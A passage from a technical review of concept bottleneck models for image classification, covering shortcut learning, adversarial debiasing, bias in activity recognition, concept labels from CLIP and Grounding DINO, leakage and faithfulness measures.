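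Training a CBM on DISC's blended images would give its "webbed feet" detector examples of webbed feet in front of bamboo, which should help it ignore the background. But DISC chooses what to blend by class, so a link between a background and a concept within a class could survive, as in the table of counts. Wu and colleagues' proof that DISC reduces error does not cover this case, since it assumes that the model has already learned the concepts well.

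### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing trains a second network, the adversary, to recover the shortcut from the model, while the model learns to prevent this. An adversary $a$ that reads the concept scores and guesses the background $b$ gives the objective

$$\min_{f,g}\ \max_{a}\ \big[L_Y + \lambda L_C - \mu\, L_A\big(a(g(x)),\, b\big)\big]$$

where $L_A$ is the adversary's error and $\mu$ sets how much it counts. Unlike group weights, this acts directly on the scores.

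The penalty can also be too strong. In the table of counts, suppose the detector is perfect, scoring 1 exactly when a bird has webbed feet. An adversary that guesses "water" for every 1 and "land" for every 0 is right 65% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. The objective therefore penalises a perfect detector, which can reduce the penalty only by scoring some birds' feet wrongly, and this lowers concept faithfulness. One solution would be to give the adversary the true concept values as well, so that the detector is penalised only for information about the background that the true concepts do not already carry.

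An adversary can remove only the information it can find. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) removes gender information from trained representations and defines success as preventing a linear classifier from predicting gender. It notes that nonlinear classifiers may still be able to. For a CBM with a linear head, removing linear information might be enough to make the labels more robust, even if the scores still contain the shortcut in a form the head can't use.

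Penalizing all extra information, as the minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues does, requires no labels for the shortcut. With a similar penalty from Galliamov and colleagues, the label accuracy of CBMs on CUB rose with each intervention that corrected another group of concepts, whereas the accuracy of ordinary joint CBMs dipped partway through. This is evidence about computational faithfulness, but it doesn't show how the models perform when backgrounds change.

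### Gender bias in a concept bottleneck model

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested an adversary and two other repairs on a CBM. The task was to recognise 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling, in 20,792 photographs of people, and the shortcut was the person's gender. GPT-3 supplied up to 1,976 concepts, and CLIP scored them.

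Tong and colleagues measured bias amplification by testing how well someone could guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicted. They then subtracted how well someone could guess it from the true activities, after adding enough random errors to those activities to match the model's performance. A value of zero would mean that the model's predictions reveal no more about gender than the dataset does.

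At first, the CBM was less accurate than a classifier trained on CLIP's image features without concepts, and its bias amplification was only slightly lower (8.19% compared with 8.68%). Most of the concepts had nothing to do with gender, so Tong and colleagues suspected leakage. For one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the label. The top concepts, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", made sense, but using only the top 25 changed the prediction to "cooking". The other 307 contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest. So a short explanation of this prediction would have been computationally unfaithful before any repair.

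The first repair keeps only the $k$ highest concept scores in each image and sets the rest to zero. This gave a better balance of accuracy and bias than making the head's weights sparse, and it needs no gender labels. With 30 concepts per image, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 12% for a model with sparse weights and a similar number of concepts.

Removing biased concepts worked poorly. To find them, Tong and colleagues trained the CBM to predict gender and looked for the concepts with the largest weights. Some were obvious proxies, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but others were "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". Bias did not fall after they deleted biased concepts and retrained the head. They suspect that the head learned to get gender information from the remaining concepts, as Model B got the background from a foot score. Setting the biased concepts' scores to zero at test time,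 without retraining, lowered bias amplification by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

The table shows the effect of adding adversarial debiasing.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias amplification before | Bias amplification after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without concepts | 44.10% | 42.83% | 8.68% | 7.21% |
| CBM with sparse weights | 41.51% | 40.06% | 8.19% | 6.87% |
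| CBM with top-$k$ filter | 43.35% | 42.69% | 7.84% | 6.29% |

Tong and colleagues report a 28% reduction in bias from the untreated classifier without concepts to their best CBM. Adversarial training itself reduced the bias of the top-$k$ CBM by 20%. It lowered bias by about the same number of percentage points in all three models, so the concept layer does not seem to make the adversary more effective.

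The adversary received the model's output rather than its concept scores, and CLIP's scores stayed fixed. Training could therefore change how the head weighted the concepts, but not how well each score tracked its concept. The scores still contained the same gender information after training, and the head may mask it by letting the contributions of several concepts cancel out. For frying, the concepts whose average contributions grew most were clearly related to frying, but some of the largest weight changes involved unrelated concepts.

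The best model's accuracy also suggests that its explanations are long. It must have kept more than 30 concepts per image, since keeping 30 gave only 37.5% accuracy, and Tong and colleagues report that accuracy at $k = 1000$ is close to that of the classifier without concepts. They did not measure concept accuracy, repeat the 25-concept test after debiasing, or report accuracy separately for men and women, so the results concern bias in the labels and do not establish either kind of faithfulness.

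### Replacing concept labels with class averages

An older method changes the concept labels that the detectors learn from. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) addresses circumstances that affect both a photograph and its annotation. For example, reflections gave a pelagic cormorant a green tint in one picture, and the annotator recorded a green back with complete certainty, although the average value for "green back" across the species is only 0.12.

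They model a concept label $c$ as a part that depends on the class $y$, a part that depends on circumstances $u$ such as lighting, and noise. Averaging over a class removes the noise, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid y] = f_1(y) + \mathbb{E}[h(u) \mid y]$$

If the circumstances are independent of the class, the last term is the same for every class and can be subtracted. Bahadori and Heckerman therefore train the detectors to predict the class averages, then train the head on the detectors' predictions.

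A shortcut violates the assumption because it is, by definition, related to the class in the training data. If annotators see green tints mostly in forests and some species appear mostly in forests, the error remains in those species' averages. The method may also encourage shortcuts, since any background that identifies a species helps predict all of that species' concept values. The usual species-wide CUB labels have the same flaw.

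On CUB, the correction raised top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true species is among the model's top five predictions, from 39.5% to 49.3%. The detector gave the cormorant a score of 0.11 for a green back, which is right for this bird. But the detector may have identified the species and output the average for that species, as the CBMs that Bader and colleagues tested seemed to do.

Bahadori and Heckerman also tested the explanations by deleting the lowest-ranked concepts and retraining the head. The corrected model lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the ordinary one, so its ranking better identified the concepts that help predict the label. Because the head learned new weights each time, the test does not show which concepts the original head used. Bahadori and Heckerman did not test either model with changed backgrounds.

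*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026), a more recent causal approach, builds causal relations into the model and includes changed spurious correlations among its tests. On data without such changes, interventions improved label accuracy for every model compared, and the causal circuit was clearly ahead on only one of four datasets. Modeling how concepts affect one another may help a model use corrections, but it would not by itself stop a detector from relying on the background.

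### Penalising the wrong region or concept

If someone can say which features a model should use, training can penalise explanations that give weight to other features. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) compared penalties on image regions with penalties on concepts. The images showed simple rendered objects, and every image in one of the three classes contained a large cube and a large cylinder. In that class, the large cube was grey in all the training images but could be any colour in the test images.

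For an ordinary image network, they penalised saliency maps that highlighted the wrong objects. The maps improved, but test accuracy only rose from 70.3% to 70.8%. A saliency map can't separate "grey" from "cube", because both occupy the same pixels. Similarly, a penalty could keep the "webbed feet" detector from using the lake, but the detector could still use the colour of the feet instead of the webbing.

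In one concept-based model, a first network lists the shape, size, colour and material of each object, and a second network predicts the class from the list. Training penalised the second network when the importance it gave to each concept, according to Integrated Gradients, differed from the correct rule. Test accuracy rose from 81.7% to 91.3%, and the difference between the model's explanations and the correct ones fell by 73%.

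These figures come from the same models before and after a repair, which is rare. But the second figure measures whether the explanation matches what the model *should* use, not what it does use, and the penalty trained the model to improve that figure. The higher accuracy on cubes of other colours is better evidence that the model stopped relying on grey.

The penalty did not change the concept detector, which Stammer and colleagues had trained on similar scenes without the shortcut and assumed was nearly perfect. When they replaced the detector's output with the true concepts, the repaired model was almost always right, so most of its remaining errors probably came from the detector.

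They also tried a general rule that the colour grey should never matter, without specifying what the model should use instead. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Accuracy on the other two classes must therefore have fallen by about 13 points on average.

### Resistance to small perturbations

Some papers use "robustness" to mean resistance to tiny, deliberate changes to an image. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that change each pixel by at most a small amount to add or remove concepts while keeping the predicted label the same. In a knee x-ray, for example, the attack could make the model report bone spurs without changing the severity grade.

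Sinha and colleagues found that such attacks succeeded more easily against jointly trained CBMs than against sequential ones. Their defence trains the model on attacked images. It also trains the concept detector alone for the first half of training, then both parts together.

A model that passes this test can still depend on a shortcut. A "webbed feet" detector that responds only to lakes may give stable scores when faint noise is added, since the lake is still visible. A detector that uses the feet may still fail when an attacker alters their pixels. The attacks show that a concept explanation can change while the label stays the same, but they don't show which features a detector uses on ordinary photographs.

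*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) tests larger changes, both geometric and semantic, on a standard network and a post-hoc CBM. The concept layer changed where and how the model was sensitive, but did not consistently make it more robust.

### Measuring both on the same models

A short literature search found no experiment that measures both a CBM's worst-group accuracy and its faithfulness before and after training the model to ignore a shortcut, though one may exist.

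The closest study is *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), which removes the background from test images and measures how far concept accuracy and label accuracy fall in the same models. Both fell less in the paper's own design, LDCBM, than in the models it was compared with. The paper also scores how well each model organises the internal evidence for its concepts, and tests interventions. Models that organised this evidence better were less sensitive to the background, though the mechanism seemed to vary between datasets.

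Measuring the concepts and the label separately can reveal a model that still predicts labels correctly without the background but no longer scores concepts correctly, like the hypothetical model with the broad bill. However, the paper compares different designs, not one model before and after a repair, and its figures come from a single run per model and dataset. An average over masked images is also weak evidence of how a model performs on the worst group, because masking only removes the usual clue, whereas a forest behind a waterbird is a misleading one.

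## Concepts labelled by other models instead of people

Retraining a concept detector requires images with concept labels, which most tasks lack. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes needing these labels for the whole training set as a key limitation of ordinary CBMs. Many recent CBMs therefore take their labels from a separate image collection or from another model. If a model supplies the labels, any shortcut it uses becomes part of the concept's meaning. For example, if the labelling model labels a picture "boat" whenever it shows water, the CBM learns a "boat" score that responds to water, and the score is correct according to the CBM's training labels.

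### Where the labels come from

The fixed network in a post-hoc CBM turns an image into a list of numbers called activations. The concept layer computes each concept's score as a weighted sum of these activations, and the weights define a direction in activation space. To find the direction for "striped", an engineer gathers pictures with and without stripes, often from Broden, a large collection with concept labels. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the direction can be the difference between the two groups' average activations, or the weights of a linear classifier that separates the groups. One variant also passes the activations to the label head, which preserves accuracy but lets the head predict labels without relying on the concepts.

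*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) doesn't need images labelled with concepts. A language model lists concepts for each class, and CLIP turns every image and every concept name into a vector. The cosine similarity between an image's vector and a concept's vector, which is high when they point the same way, serves as the concept label. *VLG-CBM* (2024) instead uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text describes. If the detector finds a match with enough confidence, the concept counts as present.

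### High label accuracy from meaningless concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether label accuracy is informative about concepts by replacing learned directions with random ones and training only the label head. As they added random directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, approached that of the network without a bottleneck. CBMs with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

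Random directions work because they preserve the information in the activations. Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a CBM has two meaningless concepts:

$$c_1 = 0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2, \qquad c_2 = 0.8a_1 - 0.6a_2$$

Then $0.6c_1 + 0.8c_2 = a_1$ and $0.8c_1 - 0.6c_2 = a_2$. A linear head can recover both activations and do whatever the network's original last layer did. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version. If the activations $a$ lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace with basis $U$, and the matrix $P$ contains at least $m$ random directions, then with probability 1

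$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}Pa$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. A network with 2,000 activations that vary in only 50 independent ways would need just 50 random concepts.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a related "linearity problem". If the concept layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $W_c$ and the head multiplies the resulting scores by $W_f$, the two steps are equivalent to one multiplication by $W_f W_c$. Accuracy stayed above 85% when they trained linear CBMs on 100 ImageNet classes using either random letter strings or terms from Roman law as concepts.

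A linear head on accurate scores for feet and wings also collapses into a single matrix, and its explanation can still be true, so the algebra alone doesn't make an explanation false. The stronger evidence is that accuracy hardly depended on which concepts the models had. Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear step to the concept layer. With that step, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on the ImageNet classes by about 25 points. Since the non-linear model reached 85.5% with relevant concepts, it must still have labelled about 60% of images correctly with irrelevant ones, when guessing would give 1%. They acknowledge that their models need further tests for leakage.

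They also suggest checking a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest similarity scores, convert the scores to probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. On the ImageNet classes, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for concepts from Roman law, where the maximum is 4.61. On CUB the gap was much smaller, 4.31 against 4.49. This check can catch a useless list, but it would not detect a "boat" score that responds strongly to water.

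The labelling procedure can also reveal the class. VLG-CBM searches an image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* replaced all the concept names with random text and showed examples in which VLG-CBM still predicted the right class from one or two concepts. If a nonsense word is listed only for gulls, only pictures of gulls can get a positive label for it, so a detector trained on those labels learns to detect gulls. *VLG-CBM* recommends controlling leakage by limiting how many concepts the head uses, but a limit of five would not have prevented these predictions, which needed only one or two.

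### Bad concepts behind perfect labels

To measure the concepts themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects, such as a red striped square, each labelled with its true shape, colour and texture. The fixed network had learned to identify objects in pictures that contained several. The CBMs built on it had to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes. The table compares the accuracy of each model's own head with that of an oracle head, which applies the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts.

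| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, own head | Label accuracy, oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, single objects (the task itself) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, out-of-domain pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
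| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Judged only by their own label accuracy, all eight models appear to work. Leakage scores would not have helped either. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed two of them for the first four models. One was highest for the model with perfect concepts (0.56) and lowest for the out-of-domain model (0.41). The other, from Makonnen and colleagues, was between 0.004 and 0.005 for all four, because the true concepts already determine the class on Elements.

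### Concepts learned from different pictures

The first four models learned from correct labels, so their differences come from the pictures. Stripes in an abstract pattern may produce different activations from stripes on a small square, and a direction that finds the first can miss the second. Such a change in the inputs, with the meaning of the concept unchanged, is a covariate shift. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known bound from research on domain adaptation:

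$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ is the concept error on the task's images, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the concept error on the auxiliary images. The divergence $\hat{d}$ measures how different the two sets are, and $\Omega$ accounts for limited data. $\lambda$ is the error of the best single concept layer for both sets.

The estimate of $\hat{d}$ comes from a classifier trained on the network's activations to tell the two sets apart. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, then $\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. On Elements, the estimates correlated above 0.9 with the actual rise in concept error on the new pictures. In a comparison of Broden with CUB, the correlation was above 0.85. The method is practical because it needs no concept labels for the task.

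Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible because the concept means the same thing in both sets. That may be optimistic, since a linear layer on a fixed network might have no single direction that works for both. A low divergence also does not protect against a shortcut that the two sets share. If nearly every boat in both sets is on water, a "boat" score that tracks water will look accurate on both but fail on a photo of a boat on a trailer.

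The CUB comparison itself contains a shortcut. To imitate a task without concept labels, Schmalwasser and colleagues took the positive examples of each concept from the auxiliary set and the negative examples from the target set. When Broden supplied the positives and CUB the negatives, a detector could separate them by whether a picture looked like a CUB photograph, without recognising the concept. Part of the measured error may come from this design rather than from the difference between the datasets.

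### When labelling errors cancel

A labelling model avoids this mismatch because it can label the task's own images, but it makes errors of its own. Let $\delta_k(x)$ be the error for concept $k$ on image $x$, which is the supplied label minus the true one, and let $f_j(x)$ be the $j$-th activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a linear concept layer trained on the supplied labels is also the best one for the true labels only if

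$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_k(x)\, f_j(x)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } j$$

At the end of training, no small change to the weights improves the fit to the supplied labels. Whether a small change would still improve the fit to the true labels depends only on these averages, which are all zero if the labels are correct or if their errors have no systematic relation to anything the network detects.

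Suppose 100 of 200 photographs show water, and 60 of those also show boats. The other 100 show neither. A model that answers "boat" for every water photograph makes 40 errors of +1. If an activation is 1 for water and 0 otherwise, the average product of error and activation is 40/200 = 0.2, so training pulls the "boat" score toward water.

Now suppose the model misses 20 of the boats and reports 20 that aren't there, all on water. The average for the water activation is zero. But an activation that is 1 only for boats gives −0.1, because it includes the missed boats and excludes the false reports. So random mistakes in yes-or-no labels do not cancel completely, since a mistake can only lower a 1 or raise a 0. With 25% of labels flipped at random, the best-fitting score is 0.75 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent.

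Schmalwasser and colleagues define a faithful score as one that equals the expected concept value, so 0.75 is wrong for an object that certainly has stripes. But it is still above 0.5 and above the score of every object without stripes. This is probably why random errors did so little harm on Elements, where concept accuracy and oracle-head accuracy were both 98%. Schmalwasser and colleagues found no systematic correlation between random flips and activations. One would expect activations to be uncorrelated with whether an error occurs, but to be correlated with its sign.

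### Two puzzles about Grounding DINO

Concept accuracy was 85% with labels from Grounding DINO and 56% with labels from CLIP. But the oracle head got only 4% of labels right with Grounding DINO, close to the 3% expected from guessing, whereas it got 54% right with CLIP.

The rarity of each concept explains much of this. Every object has one shape, one colour and one texture. Four shapes, three colours and three textures would produce the 36 classes, and then each picture would have only three of the ten concepts. A detector that always answered "absent" would be 70% accurate. (Other ways to get 36 classes from three attributes make the average concept rarer still.)

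Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but struggled to detect other concepts, perhaps because plain shapes on white are unlike the photographs it learned from. A detector that recognised triangles and blue objects but never reported any other concept would have a concept accuracy of about 76%. But it could distinguish only blue triangles, other triangles, other blue objects and everything else, so even the best head could get only 4 of the 36 classes right, or 11%.

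Concept accuracy can also understate how well a model has learned the concepts. The model that learned from groups of objects sharing a concept had a concept accuracy of 70%, no better than always answering "absent", but an oracle-head accuracy of 99%. Its directions were almost identical to the correct ones, so the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was probably in the wrong place. An oracle head that compares soft scores can still work when the cut-off is wrong.

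The average correlation between the label errors and the activations was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO on this measure because its correlation was the lowest. This is also puzzling, since Grounding DINO had the worst oracle-head result of the three.

The differences are too small to support a ranking. A correlation also ignores the size of the errors, which Schmalwasser and colleagues say matters too. Averaging the correlations with single activations can also hide a strong pattern. If an error is the sum of 50 independent activations with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, even though the activations determine it completely. A model that misses a concept also makes systematic errors. If it never detects stripes, its error is −1 on every striped object and 0 on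 all others, so its errors correlate with the activations exactly as strongly as the stripes do.

### Labels for photographs

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues compared labels from three models with human labels. Grounding DINO did much better on bird photographs than on faces or rendered shapes. On the bird dataset CUB, it had a precision of 97% (the share of its positive labels that were right) and a recall of 90% (the share of present concepts that it found). Its precision and recall were 56% and 54% on the celebrity faces of CelebA, and 18% and 64% on the shapes. CLIP was mediocre on CUB, with 53% precision and 58% recall, and worse on the shapes.

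The CUB result warrants some caution. If Grounding DINO searched each photograph only for the attributes listed for that species, as is usual in VLG-CBM, most of its detections would count as correct regardless of what the photograph showed, because CUB's labels apply to whole species.

Debole and colleagues also trained CBMs on such labels. On CUB, a label-free CBM predicted the species about as well as an ordinary CBM (F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.69), but its reported concept AUC was 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary CBM. Taken literally, an AUC of 0.25 would mean that the detectors usually ranked images without a concept above images with it. The values may be on a different scale, so the order of the models is more informative than the numbers.

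On CelebA, where the task was to predict gender, VLG-CBM had a higher F1 score than the ordinary CBM (0.98 against 0.95) but much worse concepts. Debole and colleagues measured leakage by predicting the label from the concepts least related to it, first using the concepts' true values and then using the model's scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gain from using the model's scores was 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.41 for the ordinary CBM. Human labels therefore reduced leakage on this task but did not eliminate it.

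Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine three properties in one number. These are label accuracy $A$, sparsity $S$ (the share of concepts that are inactive in an image) and precision $P$ (the share of active concepts that are really present):

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{1/A + 1/S + 1/P}$$

This harmonic mean is low if any of the three is low. The table shows results on CUB with all 312 attributes. The first two models select concepts by the same method but get their concept scores from different sources.

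| Model | Label accuracy | Concept precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on human labels | 77.5% | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| CLIP similarities | 76.4% | 18.3% | 0.38 |
| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 16.9% | 0.35 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 10.9% | 0.25 |

The first two models are almost equally accurate, but more than four-fifths of the concepts the CLIP model uses are absent from the bird. The two example birds Panousis and Marcos show have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so picking attributes at random would give about 9% precision, not much below the post-hoc CBM's. Panousis and Marcos point out that the label-free and post-hoc designs were meant for much larger concept lists, so the comparison may be unfair to those designs.

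Ordinary concept accuracy hides the problem here, as it did on Elements. One CLIP-based model predicted 88.2% of the attributes correctly with a precision of 18%, while a model trained on human labels predicted 90.1% correctly with a precision of 53%. Always answering "absent" would be about as accurate as either model.

Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for various images and asked whether they thought the model had classified each image correctly. Average confidence in a model correlated with its Clarity at 0.97. This suggests that people trust explanations made of correct concepts, but their trust is better evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful to the model's computation. For example, the concept "webbed feet" could be active only for birds that have them, even if the model classified those birds by the water in the image.

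### Why retraining the label head is not enough

Retraining only the head leaves the concept scores unchanged, as in CBDebug's repair of a post-hoc CBM. If labels from another model have tied "boat" to water, the "boat" score will still depend on water after the repair.

The labels can nevertheless become fully robust. Suppose all waterbirds have webbed feet and no landbirds do, and a labelling model's mistakes have produced these two scores:

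$$s_{\text{feet}} = 0.5\,\text{feet} + 0.5\,\text{water}, \qquad s_{\text{lake}} = \text{water}$$

A head trained on balanced backgrounds can compute $2s_{\text{feet}} - s_{\text{lake}}$, which on any background is 1 for birds with webbed feet and 0 for other birds, so worst-group accuracy is 100%. But the explanation for a duck on a lake lists +2 for "webbed feet" and −1 for "lake". A reader would conclude that the lake counted against "waterbird", when the negative weight only cancels the lake's effect on the "webbed feet" score.

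If the expert deleted "lake" as a shortcut, this model would get worse, because only the "lake" score can correct the other score. The remaining score would be 0.5 for both a duck on land and a robin by a pond, so any head would have to give them the same label. Either all the waterbirds on land or all the landbirds on water would be misclassified, and worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

Correcting the score itself requires better concept labels and a new concept layer. Debole and colleagues suggest using the labelling model's confidence during training and asking people to label the concepts it labels badly. For "boat", testing the model on photographs of empty harbours and of boats on trailers would quickly show whether its labels depend on water. Even perfect labels may not be enough for a post-hoc CBM, because its concept layer can only combine the activations of a fixed network. If those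 activations don't distinguish webbed feet from water, the network needs retraining too.
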